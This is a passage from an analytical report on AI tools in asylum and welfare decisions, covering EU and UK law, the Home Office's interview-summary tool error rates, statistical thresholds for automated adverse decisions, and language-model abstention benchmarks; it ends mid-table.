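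A model can also predict asylum decisions well without learning anything about the danger applicants face. *Asylum Decision Making Bias Variability and Political Influence*, an online research summary, describes a 2022 machine-learning study of nearly 6 million US immigration court proceedings. Factors outside the merits of the case, mainly the judge and the political climate, explained over 58% of the variation in decisions. This does not mean that 58% of the decisions were wrong. But a model that has learned which judges refuse most applicants may predict refusals accurately and be useless for identifying refugees.

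Appeal rulings make better test material because a second decision-maker has looked for mistakes. *ImmigrationReason* (Afsharrad, 2026) compiles 12,375 rulings on employment-based visas from a US appeals office. The office disagreed completely with the original decision in 12% of cases and partly in another 29.5%. The collection includes about 9,000 quotations in which the office criticised the original decision, and developers could use them to build a system that checks refusals for errors. Afsharrad also warns that modern rulings announce the result in the opening paragraph, so a model tested on the whole text can "predict" the outcome by copying it.

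Even appeal rulings leave out everyone who could not or did not appeal. Visa petitions also differ from asylum claims, which depend heavily on the applicant's own account. An authority could reduce these gaps by asking independent experts to review a random sample of refusals without showing them the original result. The experts could still be wrong about who is in danger, but their judgments would at least not reproduce one official's habits.

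### What the law permits

Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and national law can add exceptions with safeguards. Lawyers have long worried about the word "solely", as Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* notes, because an organisation might try to escape the rule by having an employee pass on the computer's answer.

The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment, made this harder. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated scores that lenders used when deciding whether to offer credit. It argued that the lenders made the decisions, but the EU's highest court held that the score itself is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, the National Law Review explains. The court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if the affected person never invokes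 it, according to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*.

The same reasoning could apply when a welfare office draws strongly on a fraud score to stop a benefit. It is less likely to help an asylum seeker when an official relied on a misleading interview summary, because a summary doesn't score anyone or point to an outcome. The European Commission later proposed relaxing Article 22, but *The Digital Omnibus*, by the digital rights network EDRi, reported in early 2026 that the member states' draft no longer contained the proposal.

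The EU's AI Act has a wider reach because it also covers systems that only assist officials. Its list of high-risk uses includes examining asylum, visa and residence applications, assessing the risk a migrant poses, and deciding whether to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim essential benefits. High-risk systems are legal but must meet requirements such as accuracy and human oversight. According to the European Commission's draft, adding a human decision-maker does not take a system off the list. A tool that flags benefit claims for a fraud investigation is therefore high-risk even if a caseworker makes every decision.

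Developers can exempt a system based on their own assessment that it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and does not profile people. The draft guidelines are not binding. EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026) reported that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026.

The EU's high-risk rules do not apply to these uses yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. Systems for public authorities that are already in use by then have until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless a significant design change brings them under the rules sooner. A welfare office that introduces a fraud-scoring tool in November 2027 could therefore use it for more than two and a half years before the rules apply to it. AI components of the EU's large shared databases, such as its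 visa system, have until 31 December 2030 if they were in service before 2 August 2027, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

The UK is more permissive. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced its version of Article 22 and generally allows significant decisions without meaningful human involvement. The organisation must still inform the person and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. The Act keeps tighter limits on automated decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health, religion or political opinions. Asylum files contain a lot of this data, so these limits should cover most fully automated asylum decisions. A benefit decision based only on income could fall under the looser rule.

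Many of these protections may still not cover support tools, even influential ones. If a British caseworker reads an AI summary of an interview and then writes the decision, the safeguards for automated decisions probably do not apply, because a person has been meaningfully involved. In the EU, such a tool would fall within the AI Act's list, but the Commission's draft exempts "neutral summaries" of asylum interviews as preparatory work.

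That exemption is hard to reconcile with the draft's treatment of filing tools, which qualify only if they neither rank documents by importance nor omit any. Every summary omits something, and choosing what to omit requires a judgment about what matters to the claim. The draft is more careful about medical reports in benefit cases, exempting summaries of them on the basis that the case handler must also review the relevant information in the reports. Applying the same condition to asylum interviews would answer much of Alsherif and Deen's objection, but the summaries would then save less time.

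### Matching roles to the harm

Officials' inconsistency is a good reason to use AI to find doubtful refusals and speed up strong claims. It is a much weaker reason to let AI recommend refusals that could lead to irreversible harm, because no one has shown that a model can identify who is at risk better than officials can.

The table shows which roles for AI each position would accept, depending on how far a wrongful refusal or termination could be undone. It leaves out the ban, which rules out the current asylum tools and does not address benefits. "Graded automation" means Canada's rule that a human must make the final decision once errors are difficult to reverse.

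| Role of AI | Reversible or likely reversible | Difficult to reverse | Irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filing, transcribing or translating | Support only; human decides; favourable only; graded automation | Same | Same |
| Summarising evidence | Human decides; favourable only; graded automation; disputed under support only | Same | Same |
| Recommending refusal or termination | Human decides; graded automation | Same | Same |
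| Approving without an official | Favourable only; graded automation | Favourable only | Favourable only, though Canada leaves refugee claims to officers |
| Refusing or terminating without an official | Graded automation | None | None |

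## Measuring how often the system is wrong

Before an authority relies on an AI tool to summarise evidence, it needs to know how often the summaries are wrong and how often a wrong summary leads to a wrong decision. The Home Office has released some figures on faulty summaries from its Asylum Case Summarisation (ACS) tool, which summarises interviews, but very little on the decisions that followed them.

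### The 2024 pilot

The Home Office tested ACS in two decision-making units, chosen because they were available. In May and June 2024, 60 caseworkers used the tool and 15 worked without it. In September and October, 45 used it and 15 did not. According to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), the caseworkers logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without. Those with a summary got through the transcript 23 minutes (32%) faster on average, which implies about 49 minutes instead of 72. The caseworkers reported these times themselves, and the Home Office does not say that it assigned people or cases to the two groups at random.

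During the pilot, technical specialists read every summary before a caseworker could use it. They withdrew the 9% they judged inaccurate or incomplete, and those cases went ahead in the usual way. This was a sensible precaution, but it means the pilot only tested how caseworkers decide after specialists have removed the bad summaries. Since the tool went to all caseworkers in April 2026, specialists have checked only a small sample, so a caseworker may now receive a summary that would have been withdrawn during the pilot.

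The Home Office assessed the decisions themselves using Calibre, its system for recording quality checks. An assessor scores each decision from 1 to 5. Scores of 1 and 2 mean only minor errors, and 3 means at least one significant error. A 4 means a serious error but a probably correct outcome, while a 5 usually means the outcome is probably wrong. In the pilot, similar shares of the sampled decisions passed in both groups, and the assessors did not attribute any of the failures to the tool. The Home Office concluded that the tool "did not impact on decision quality".

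The pilot was too small to support that conclusion. *An inspection of asylum casework*, by the UK's chief inspector of borders and immigration (Tuckett, 2026), gives the Calibre scores of 3,040 decisions from the year to October 2025. Of these, 54% were satisfactory, 40% were unsatisfactory but reached the right outcome, and 6% were unsatisfactory and wrong. If assessors had scored every pilot decision and found 6% wrong both with and without the tool, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would still extend about 5 percentage points either way. The tool could therefore have raised the rate of wrong decisions from 6% to 11% without the pilot detecting it.

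The assessors scored only some of the decisions, and the evaluation does not report how many. They would have needed to score about 2,550 decisions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6% to 8%.

Calibre scores are also unreliable. Tuckett's inspectors calculated that 54% of decisions were satisfactory, but the Home Office's figure for the same period was 62%, and the inspectors could not reconcile the two. Senior caseworkers check the work of the specialists who do the scoring, and only 38% of those checks on decisions had satisfactory results.

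The evidence from users is even more limited. Only 26 of the 60 caseworkers in the first phase answered the survey, and the Home Office discarded the second-phase survey because only six people replied. Of the 26, 77% said the summary helped them to understand a case quickly, but only 42% said it gave them the right amount of information. The often-quoted figure that 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries probably represents six people. None of the 11 caseworkers interviewed thought the summaries had influenced their decisions, but people may not notice their own automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

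The Home Office holds more information about the evaluation, but the public may not see it soon. In *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026), the UK's information regulator, the ICO, ruled that the department could withhold what a member of the public had requested, partly because it concerned government policymaking.

### Checks on live summaries

Between April and July 2026, Home Office specialists checked 203 summaries from live cases. They passed 139 and failed 45, or 22%. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports these results from answers to freedom of information requests. Summaries that fail or that a specialist flags go to a second review, and 30 of the 56 that reached this stage failed.

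The passes and failures add up to only 184, which leaves 19 summaries unexplained. The specialists may have flagged these for a second opinion without passing or failing them, but Illingworth does not say so. The numbers don't quite fit this explanation, because 45 failures and 19 flagged summaries make 64, eight more than the second reviewers examined. Perhaps those eight were still waiting for a second review. If all 19 should have failed, the failure rate would be 32%.

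A sample of 203 also leaves some uncertainty because of chance. If *p* is the share that failed and *n* is the number checked, the margin of error at 95% confidence is roughly

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = 1.96 × √(0.222 × 0.778/203) ≈ 0.057,

or about 6 percentage points either way. The Wilson interval, a slightly more accurate method, gives a range of about 17% to 28%. This assumes that the specialists chose the summaries at random. If they picked cases that already looked doubtful, 22% is too high, and if they picked simple ones, it is too low.

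A random sample of 203 summaries would measure the error rate almost as precisely for 7 million summaries as for 7,000, because precision depends mainly on the size of the sample. Critics have nonetheless concentrated on how small a share of the summaries the Home Office checked. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* puts that share at 0.3%, based on an estimated 70,000 cases over the four months.

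The small sample is a bigger problem for particular groups of applicants. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) points out that nobody outside the Home Office knows how the pilot's errors were spread across nationalities, languages, or simple and complex cases. If one in twenty applicants speaks a certain language, a sample of 203 would include about ten of them. Even if all ten summaries passed, the true failure rate for that group could be as high as 26%. Checking more summaries from less common languages and complicated cases would make the Home Office much more likely to find such a problem.

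If the sample was representative and each of the 70,000 cases had a summary, about 15,000 summaries (range 12,000 to 20,000) would have failed the check. These figures are rough because the Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries the tool produced. Caseworkers sent only seven reports in four months to the inbox for problems with the tool, so the low number of complaints is not evidence that the summaries are good.

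### What counts as a failed summary

A failure rate also depends on what the checkers look for. The Home Office's marking form has five criteria, and Illingworth explains that only two can cause a summary to fail. A specialist fails a summary if it is not useful for getting to know the case, or if it scores 2 or below for factual consistency with the interview. The specialist also scores relevance, which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a low relevance score cannot cause the summary to fail.

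A summary could omit an applicant's only mention of her brother's detention and still get a high consistency score if everything else was accurate. A careful specialist might judge the summary not useful, but the form does not require them to. The 22% may therefore miss some of the errors most likely to hurt an applicant.

The pilot counted missing information as a reason to withdraw a summary, so its 9% and the later 22% measure different things. The first row of the table assumes that the 334 cases logged with the tool were those left after the withdrawals, which would mean the specialists read about 367 summaries and withdrew 33.

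| Check | Summaries checked | Failed | 95% range | Grounds for failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, 2024 | About 367 | 33 (9%) | 6–12% | Inaccurate or missing information |
| Live use, first review | 203 | 45 (22%) | 17–28% | Not useful, or low consistency score |
| Live use, second review | 56 of the 203 | 30 (15% of the 203) | 11–20% | Failed again |

Open Rights Group concluded that both later rates were "significantly higher" than the pilot's, according to EIN's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*. Chance could not easily explain the gap between 9% and 22%, but the gap between 9% and 15% is less certain. Because the checkers used different criteria, neither gap proves that the tool got worse. The Home Office could settle this by marking the pilot summaries again with the new form.

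None of these rates applies to AI in general. Documents that Open Rights Group obtained indicate that ACS uses GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, while the Home Office has said publicly only that it uses a large language model. Newer models are much stronger, and a different prompt could also change the results. But a newer model may not fix every kind of error. When Illingworth tested four chatbots on health questions in October 2026, the factual errors had gone but the omissions remained. That test was informal and on another subject, but it is a reason for the Home Office to test a new model before switching to it, and to fail summaries for omissions as well as factual errors.

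There is even less evidence on the accuracy of Asylum Policy Search (APS), the Home Office's tool for searching country policy. In its pilot, 50 caseworkers used APS on 270 cases and 30 worked without it on 214. It saved an average of 37 minutes per case. Users said that it gave enough information for 82% of their queries, and 79% of the 39 who answered a survey were confident that its answers were accurate. But a user who has not read the policy document cannot tell what the answer left out. Tuckett found that the tool's effectiveness and reliability "were varied". The Home Office said in *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament, that specialists were still testing APS after its launch. By August 2026, according to EIN, a minister had confirmed that this testing had stopped.

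### Saving time while reading everything

Ministers have said both that ACS saves 23 minutes per case and that caseworkers still read all the evidence. Norris (2026), the minister then responsible, said in a written answer, *Asylum*, that the tool was an aid that could not decide a claim and that officials must consider the full evidence. Illingworth objects that the 23 minutes would have been spent reading the transcript, so the tool saves time only to the extent that caseworkers read the summary instead.

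This is a strong objection, but both claims could be true. A caseworker might read the whole transcript once, then reread it several times while writing the decision. Some users in the pilot described the summary as a refresher, and it could replace the later readings but not the first. The pilot cannot show whether this happened, because its figures do not separate first readings from later ones. To find out, the Home Office could record when caseworkers open each transcript and for how long, although an open document does not prove that anyone is reading it.

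Page references would help too. In the pilot, the summaries did not show where a fact appeared in the transcript, because the designers wanted to keep the tool simple. Caseworkers who doubted a sentence had to search 50 pages or more, and some said they saved little time as a result.

The figures published since the rollout do not show that ACS saved much time. Open Rights Group calculated that caseworkers made about 42% fewer initial decisions per month than in the same period of 2025, and that the average time from interview to decision rose by 29%, as EIN reports. This does not show that ACS slowed caseworkers down, since asylum claims also fell by 21% in the year to June 2026, according to EIN's *Asylum claims decline by 21% in year ending June 2026*, and Tuckett found that caseworkers had been leaving at a rate of 42% a year.

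The Home Office replied to these criticisms in a statement to WIRED. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) quotes a spokesperson saying the tools "cannot be used in isolation and do not make decisions on claims". The spokesperson also said the department regularly monitors the tools and has committed to publishing updated evaluations. The borders inspectorate has asked Open Rights Group for more information as it chooses its inspections for next year, but has not said whether it will investigate.

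### From a wrong summary to a wrong decision

The Home Office is right that a failed summary is not the same as a wrong decision. A caseworker who reads the transcript may notice the mistake, and some mistakes would not change the outcome. A caseworker can also wrongly refuse a claim after reading a perfect summary.

A faulty summary changes the outcome only if the fault concerns an important fact, the caseworker misses it, and the correct fact would have changed the decision. Suppose 2,200 out of 10,000 cases have a faulty summary, and a quarter of those faults, 550, concern an important fact. If caseworkers miss one in five of these, 110 go unnoticed. If half of those change the decision, the tool causes 55 wrong decisions, or about 0.6% of all cases. If caseworkers instead miss four in five, it causes 220 wrong decisions. Only the first number, 2,200, has any basis in the Home Office's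 data, so nobody can say which estimate is more accurate.

A randomised trial would provide the missing evidence. The Home Office could randomly assign cases to be decided with or without a summary. Independent experts would then review the complete files without knowing which cases had a summary. They would record wrongful refusals and wrongful grants separately, because the two could cancel out in a combined total. They would then compare each summary with the transcript and note whether any mistake in the summary appeared in the caseworker's reasons.

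The trial would need roughly 5,100 decisions to detect a rise from 6% to 8%. Assessors scored 3,040 decisions in the year that Tuckett examined, so at that pace the trial would take about 20 months. The Home Office would also have to make sure that the group without a summary was not using other AI. In a survey by inspectors in summer 2025, 38 of 252 caseworkers said they had used AI tools other than ACS and APS. Inspectors also found evidence that staff had improperly used Copilot and ChatGPT in decision letters and interviews.

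A much easier first step would be to reopen the 45 cases in which the summary failed. Reviewers could check whether the fault affected the decision, and correct any wrongful refusal before the person has to leave. Forty-five cases are too few to rule out a problem, because even if none of the faults had affected a decision, the true share that do could still be as high as 6%. But finding even a few that had would show that caseworkers do not always catch the tool's mistakes.

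### Why appeal results mislead

Authorities and critics often use appeal results to estimate how many decisions are wrong, because the data already exist. But only some people appeal, and they may differ a great deal from those who don't. Someone with a good lawyer and clear evidence is more likely to appeal than someone who cannot read the decision letter, but someone with a weak claim may also appeal to stay in the country for longer. So the success rate among people who appeal could be higher or lower than the error rate among everyone the authority refused.

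Appeal results alone cannot show what share of all refusals are wrong, because they leave out the people who did not appeal. Suppose an authority refuses 1,000 people, 115 appeal and 93 win. Assuming the tribunal was right every time, the error rate could be anywhere from 9.3%, if none of the 885 people who did not appeal should have won, to (93 + 885)/1,000, or 97.8%, if all of them should have. A critic who treats the 81% success rate on appeal as the error rate for all refusals is guessing about those 885 people, and so is an authority that uses 9.3%.

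Reviewing a random sample of the refusals that nobody appealed would give a much narrower range for the error rate. Suppose experts review 200 of the 885 and find that 30, or 15%, were wrong. About 133 of the 885 would then be wrong, which brings the total to 226 and the error rate to about 23%. Allowing for chance in the sample, the range is 19% to 28%. That estimate is far more informative than the critic's 81% or the authority's 9.3%.

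### UK asylum appeals

In the UK, the appeal success rate depends on which cases you count. *A quick one from me on the stats* gives the tribunal's figures for July to September 2025. The tribunal decided 49% of the asylum appeals that concluded in those months, and another 37% ended because the applicant or the Home Office withdrew. Among the appeals the tribunal decided, 39% succeeded.

Out of every 100 concluded appeals, the applicant won about 19 at the tribunal and 37 ended in withdrawal. If the Home Office gave up all 37 because the refusal was wrong, the total number of wrong refusals would be 56. The true number is probably between 19 and 56, but the published figures do not include the reason each appeal ended. Newswav's *Home Office use of AI in asylum cases could be unlawful* reports a similar gap in later figures from the Refugee Council, a charity. In its analysis from early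 2026, the charity found that 36% of the appeals the tribunal decided succeeded, and that the figure rose to 66% when cases the Home Office reconsidered were included.

Reconsideration often means that the original decision was wrong, but not always. A Home Office unit reviews a limited number of refusals before the hearing. Tuckett reports that 74% of the refusals the unit withdrew in 2024 were incorrect or partly flawed.

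These results are hard to reconcile with the Home Office's internal finding that only 6% of decisions are probably wrong, a figure *A quick one from me on the stats* calls "unrealistically generous". But the 6% is a share of all decisions, including grants, while the tribunal rate covers only appealed refusals.

A rough calculation shows how far this can explain the gap. In the year to June 2026 the Home Office granted protection in 38% of decisions, so 1,000 decisions would include about 620 refusals. If 6% of the 1,000 decisions were wrong and all of these were refusals, there would be 60 wrongful refusals. At a success rate of 39%, about 154 tribunal hearings, or a quarter of the refusals, would produce 60 successful appeals. If more than a quarter of the people refused had a hearing with that success rate, the tribunal would be overturning some decisions that Calibre counts as correct.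 The tribunal may sometimes be right to do so, because a judge can hear the applicant in person and consider evidence that was not in the file.

Appeals also provide almost no information about wrongful grants, because people who receive protection have no reason to challenge the decision. In the late summer of 2025, a Home Office team examined 47 grants and found that 37 contained too little evidence and were therefore likely to be incorrect. Tuckett calls this a limited exercise, and a poorly evidenced grant may still have gone to a genuine refugee. But the finding suggests that hurried caseworkers wrongly grant protection as well as wrongly refuse it.

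These appeal figures cannot yet show the effect of ACS. The 2025 results predate the full rollout, and newer cases may wait a long time for a hearing. The Ministry of Justice's *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026) reports that the immigration tribunal's open caseload grew by 48% in the year to June 2026. A simple comparison of results before and after the rollout would also mislead, because the mix of cases and the conditions in applicants' countries change. For example, the share of Syrians who received asylum fell from 98% to 10%, a drop far too large to attribute to a summary tool.

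To measure errors properly from appeals, the Home Office would have to link each result to the summary the caseworker saw. Tuckett found that after the Home Office moved to a new casework system, it could not even tell its decision-making units how their appeals had ended, though it expected to fix this by the end of 2025.

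## Setting the threshold for acting, abstaining or passing the case on

In the example of the student accused of cheating, the authority acted when the estimated probability of cheating was above a threshold, τ. The best value of τ depends on how harmful each kind of error is and on the burden of having an official look at the case instead. C. K. Chow, an early researcher on machines that read printed characters, worked out the basic rule in 1970. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives a version with a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer and a smaller penalty, *c*, for declining to answer. The machine should answer only if its best answer has a probability of at least 1 − *c*, which is 90% when *c* is 0.1.

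### Working out the rule

This version treats all wrong answers alike, which makes it unsuitable for removals and benefit terminations. *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (2011) extends Chow's rule to errors with unequal costs. Let *p* be the probability that an adverse decision against a particular person would be right. Assume that a wrongful adverse decision costs 100 units, a missed one costs 1, and a review by an official who never makes a mistake costs 0.5. The authority then has three options, with these expected costs:

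- acting: 100 × (1 − *p*)
- leaving the person alone: 1 × *p*
- deferring to the official: 0.5

Acting has a lower expected loss than deferring if 100 × (1 − *p*) < 0.5, so *p* must be above 99.5%. Leaving the person alone has a lower expected loss than deferring if *p* is below 50%. The system should therefore defer every case where *p* is between 50% and 99.5%. If *p* is 98%, acting has an expected loss of 2, four times that of a review.

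More generally, if a wrongful adverse decision costs *W*, a missed adverse decision costs *M* and a review costs *D*, the upper threshold is 1 − *D*/*W* and the lower one is *D*/*M*. Deferral is worthwhile only if *D*/*W* + *D*/*M* is less than 1, which in this example means that the review must cost less than about 0.99.

If a system takes no action in a benefits or deportation case, the person's payment or status continues. An asylum applicant has no status yet, so the alternative to refusing her is granting her claim, and a system that gives no answer leaves her waiting. When a system abstains, it should therefore pass the case to an official who has time to decide it, and the abstention should never count against the person. The Indiana system that can close a case before anyone reviews the papers breaks this rule, because it turns the lack of an answer into an adverse decision.

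Real officials make mistakes, so suppose the official recognises every correct adverse decision but misses half of the wrong ones. The expected loss from deferring is now 0.5 + 50 × (1 − *p*), because half of the wrongful decisions still go ahead. This is lower than the expected loss from acting only if *p* is below 99%, and lower than the expected loss from leaving the person alone only if *p* is above 99.02%. No value of *p* meets both conditions, so deferring is never the best option. Under the formula, the authority should act when *p* is above about 99% and leave everyone else alone.

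The threshold for automatic action has fallen from 99.5% to about 99%, although the software has not improved and the official is less accurate. Someone at 99.3% would previously have had a review and would now lose her benefit automatically. Authorities should not rely on the formula alone. They can keep the upper threshold that a perfect reviewer would justify and treat the missed errors as a problem with the review. The formula also leaves out the value of waiting for evidence that may arrive later.

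The threshold for acting rises with the harm assigned to a wrongful decision. Setting that harm at 1,000 instead of 100 gives a threshold of 99.95%, and setting it at a million gives 99.99995%. As the harm grows without limit, the threshold approaches 100%, and automated adverse action is never justified for a system that can be wrong. This is the formal argument for letting software approve people but not refuse them.

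Taken literally, the argument would also stop officials from refusing anyone, because they can be wrong too, and a state that refuses any asylum claims accepts some risk of a wrongful refusal. The case for treating software differently has to rest on what an official can add, such as asking the applicant about a gap in her account and explaining the decision to a tribunal. A ban on automated refusals also has a practical advantage, because it is easy to enforce, while hardly anyone could check whether a system met a threshold of 99.99995%.

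### Who may set the costs

The weights of 100, 1 and 0.5 assigned to the outcomes are invented, and the thresholds depend entirely on them. If a wrongful decision had a weight of 20, the authority could act above 97.5%. A developer who leaves a model at the common cut-off of 50%, with no option to defer, has also chosen weights, perhaps without noticing, by treating the two errors as equally bad.

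The agency that runs the system is not well placed to decide alone how much weight each kind of error should get. It pays for the reviews, and ministers and newspapers blame it when it fails to make an adverse decision that was justified, while most of the harm from a wrongful adverse decision falls on the person and their family. A contractor with a savings target has an even stronger reason to set the threshold for acting too low.

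Legislatures already make a similar choice when they set a standard of proof. If applicants must show that they are more likely than not to qualify, the authority refuses when *p*, the probability that they do not qualify, is above 50%, as if both errors were equally harmful. If applicants only had to show a 10% chance of qualifying, the authority could refuse only when *p* was above 90%, as if a wrongful refusal were nine times as harmful as a wrongful grant.

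The UK's Nationality and Borders Act 2022 raised the standard of proof for part of an asylum claim. The share of initial decisions that granted protection fell from 77% in the year to September 2022 to 48% in the year to June 2025, a drop that EIN attributed largely to the higher standard. The mix of nationalities and other factors also changed over that period, so the exact effect is uncertain. Parliament made this change in a published Act, but an agency could have a similar effect by changing a threshold in its software, without anyone outside the agency knowing.

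Legislators, or ministers who answer to them, should therefore approve the weights given to errors and reviews, and publish the resulting thresholds, after hearing from the people the system affects. Developers can then build those thresholds into the system. The law also rules out some trade-offs. The ban on returning people to torture has no exception for expense, so a ministry could not lower the threshold to save money on reviews.

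### Showing that a system meets the threshold

A threshold of 99.5% only protects people if the system is well calibrated, meaning that it is right 99.5% of the time when it reports that confidence. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) warns that Chow's rule is not appropriate when the confidence scores are estimated from data, as they nearly always are. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) describes earlier work in which researchers also found that the rule performed poorly when the estimates contained large errors, and proposed separate thresholds for different classes of cases.

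Suppose a system reports 99.5% confidence in 10,000 cases but is right in only 97% of them. If the authority acts on all 10,000, it makes 300 wrongful adverse decisions instead of the 50 implied by the system's reported confidence. The expected loss is 3 units per case, six times that of a review.

An authority can test a system by checking a random sample of the cases in which it would act. If the true error rate is *e*, the chance of finding no errors in *n* cases is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.5%, the authority needs

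0.995ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.995 ≈ 598.

So it needs about 600 checked cases with no errors, or about 950 with one error. The table shows how the number of checked cases needed grows with the loss from a wrongful decision when the loss from a review stays at 0.5.

| Cost of a wrongful adverse decision | Threshold for acting | Checked cases needed, with no errors |
|---|---|---|
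| 10 | 95% | About 60 |
| 100 | 99.5% | About 600 |
| 1,000 | 99.95% | About 6,000 |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | About 60,000 |

At the pace of the Home Office's own assessors, 600 checks would take about ten weeks, 6,000 two years and 60,000 20 years. The checkers would also have to work out the right answer without relying on the original decision.

If the system is almost always right when it reports 99.9% confidence but often wrong when it reports 99.5%, a sample of 600 cases may contain no errors because most of them were reported at 99.9%. The authority should therefore check extra cases just above the threshold. The result also applies only to the population that the sample represents. If a group makes up 5% of cases, a random sample would have to contain about 12,000 cases to include 600 from that group.

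### Answering fewer cases

*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes a selective classifier as a model that predicts an answer and a rule for when to give it. Raising the threshold usually lowers both the error rate among the system's answers and its coverage, the share of cases it answers. Suppose a system that answers all of 10,000 benefit cases is wrong in 8% of them. With a threshold of 90%, it might answer 6,000 and be wrong in 2% of those. With a threshold of 99.5%, it might answer 1,500 and be wrong in 0.3%, and officials would have to decide the other 8,500.

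It is safer to set the highest acceptable error rate first and accept the coverage that follows, even if the software then saves little time. A manager with a backlog will be tempted to choose the coverage first.

Abstention can also make things worse for a small group. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) calls this an "insidious failure mode", because average accuracy generally improves, so the system appears to work well. The table gives an invented example in which a model assesses 1,000 people, 100 of whom gave evidence through an interpreter.

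| Group | Errors when the system answers every case | Errors when it answers only if confident |
|---|---|---|
| No interpreter | 90 of 900 (10%) | 5 of 500 (1%) |
| Interpreter | 20 of 100 (20%) | 9 of 30 (30%) |
| Everyone | 110 of 1,000 (11%) | 14 of 530 (2.6%) |

The overall error rate falls by three-quarters, but the rate among the answers for people with interpreters rises from 20% to 30%. The second rate rises because the model is often confidently wrong about these people. It may have learned to treat awkward phrasing as a sign of lying. The researchers found that selective classification can still work well if the model is equally accurate for each group before it abstains. An authority should therefore compare the groups' error rates with and without the threshold.

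### What a conformal guarantee covers

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set will include the correct one. *Fair Conformal Classification via Learning Representation-Based Groups* (2026) describes the most widely used version, split conformal prediction. The developer sets aside past cases that have known answers and were not used to train the model. Each case gets a score, which is higher when the model gave the correct answer a lower probability. The score can be 1 minus that probability.

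With 999 such cases and a target of 90%, the developer sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the 900th as the cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.8, the set for each new case includes every answer to which the model gives a probability of at least 20%. If the model gives "not entitled" 70% and "entitled" 30%, the set contains both answers and the case goes to an official. If the model gives "not entitled" 95% and "entitled" 5%, the set contains only "not entitled".

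The guarantee is that the set will contain the correct answer at least 90% of the time, on average over all cases. It holds even for a poor model, which will often have to return both answers. But it requires the new cases to come from the same population as the ones the developer set aside. (Researchers call this 90% "coverage" as well, although it is different from the share of cases in which a system answers.)

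A system guaranteed to include the correct answer in 90% of cases can be right less often when it gives a single answer. Suppose it returns both possible answers in 600 out of 1,000 cases and a single answer in the other 400. The 600 sets with both answers always include the correct one, so all 100 errors that the guarantee allows could be among the 400 single answers, and a quarter of those could be wrong. An official who reads "90% guaranteed" on a termination notice could easily miss this.

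The guarantee is also an average over the samples of past cases the developer might have drawn. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes that an unusual sample could still make the sets wrong for nearly all future cases.

An average guarantee can hide high error rates, especially for small groups. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) gives an example with 95% white and 5% black patients. Prediction sets could include the correct diagnosis for 92% of the white patients and only 62% of the black patients, and still exceed 90% overall. On a real collection of skin images, the sets met the overall target, but they included the correct answer too rarely for melanoma, a dangerous cancer, and more often than necessary for ordinary moles.

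*Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2024) cites proofs that the guarantee cannot hold for each individual without further assumptions about the data. A developer can instead choose groups in advance and calculate a separate cut-off for each, provided each group has enough past cases. For a target of 99.5%, a group needs at least 199 cases. With fewer, the method has to return both answers every time. Sending everyone in such a group to an official is the right result, although they may wait longer than other people. Separate cut-offs offer no particular protection to groups the developer did not list, such as speakers of one dialect from one town.

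### Language models that guess

The scores in these methods usually come from models that choose from a fixed list of answers, but a large language model writes its own answer and can guess without any sign of doubt. Suppose a caseworker asks a policy search tool whether police in a certain town protect members of a certain clan, and the documents don't cover this. The tool should report that it found no answer, so that the caseworker can look elsewhere and doesn't rely on a confident guess.

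*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on 20 datasets of questions that a model should decline to answer definitively. Some questions had no known answer, and others left out necessary details, rested on a false premise or relied on outdated information. Larger models were little better at abstaining than smaller ones. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning made abstention worse by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, which this training covers.

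*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found evidence that reasoning models internally distinguish problems that have no solution from those that do, although their answers often don't show it. It also proposed a way to make the models abstain more often. If the models do contain this information, better training or a separate detector could use it.

More recent models vary widely. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark from an independent testing firm, asks factual questions in fields that include law and health. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, which also include partial answers and refusals. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 51%, down from 92% for an earlier OpenAI model. In October, after the firm had removed some easy questions, Artificial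 Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported rates of 50% for both GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

The table uses the October figures to estimate how often each model answered and how often those answers were wrong, since a rate of 50% does not mean that half of a model's answers are wrong. Only fully correct and wrong responses count as answers, and the accuracy of Claude Opus 5.5 is calculated from its overall score.

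| Model | Questions correct | Questions answered | Answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
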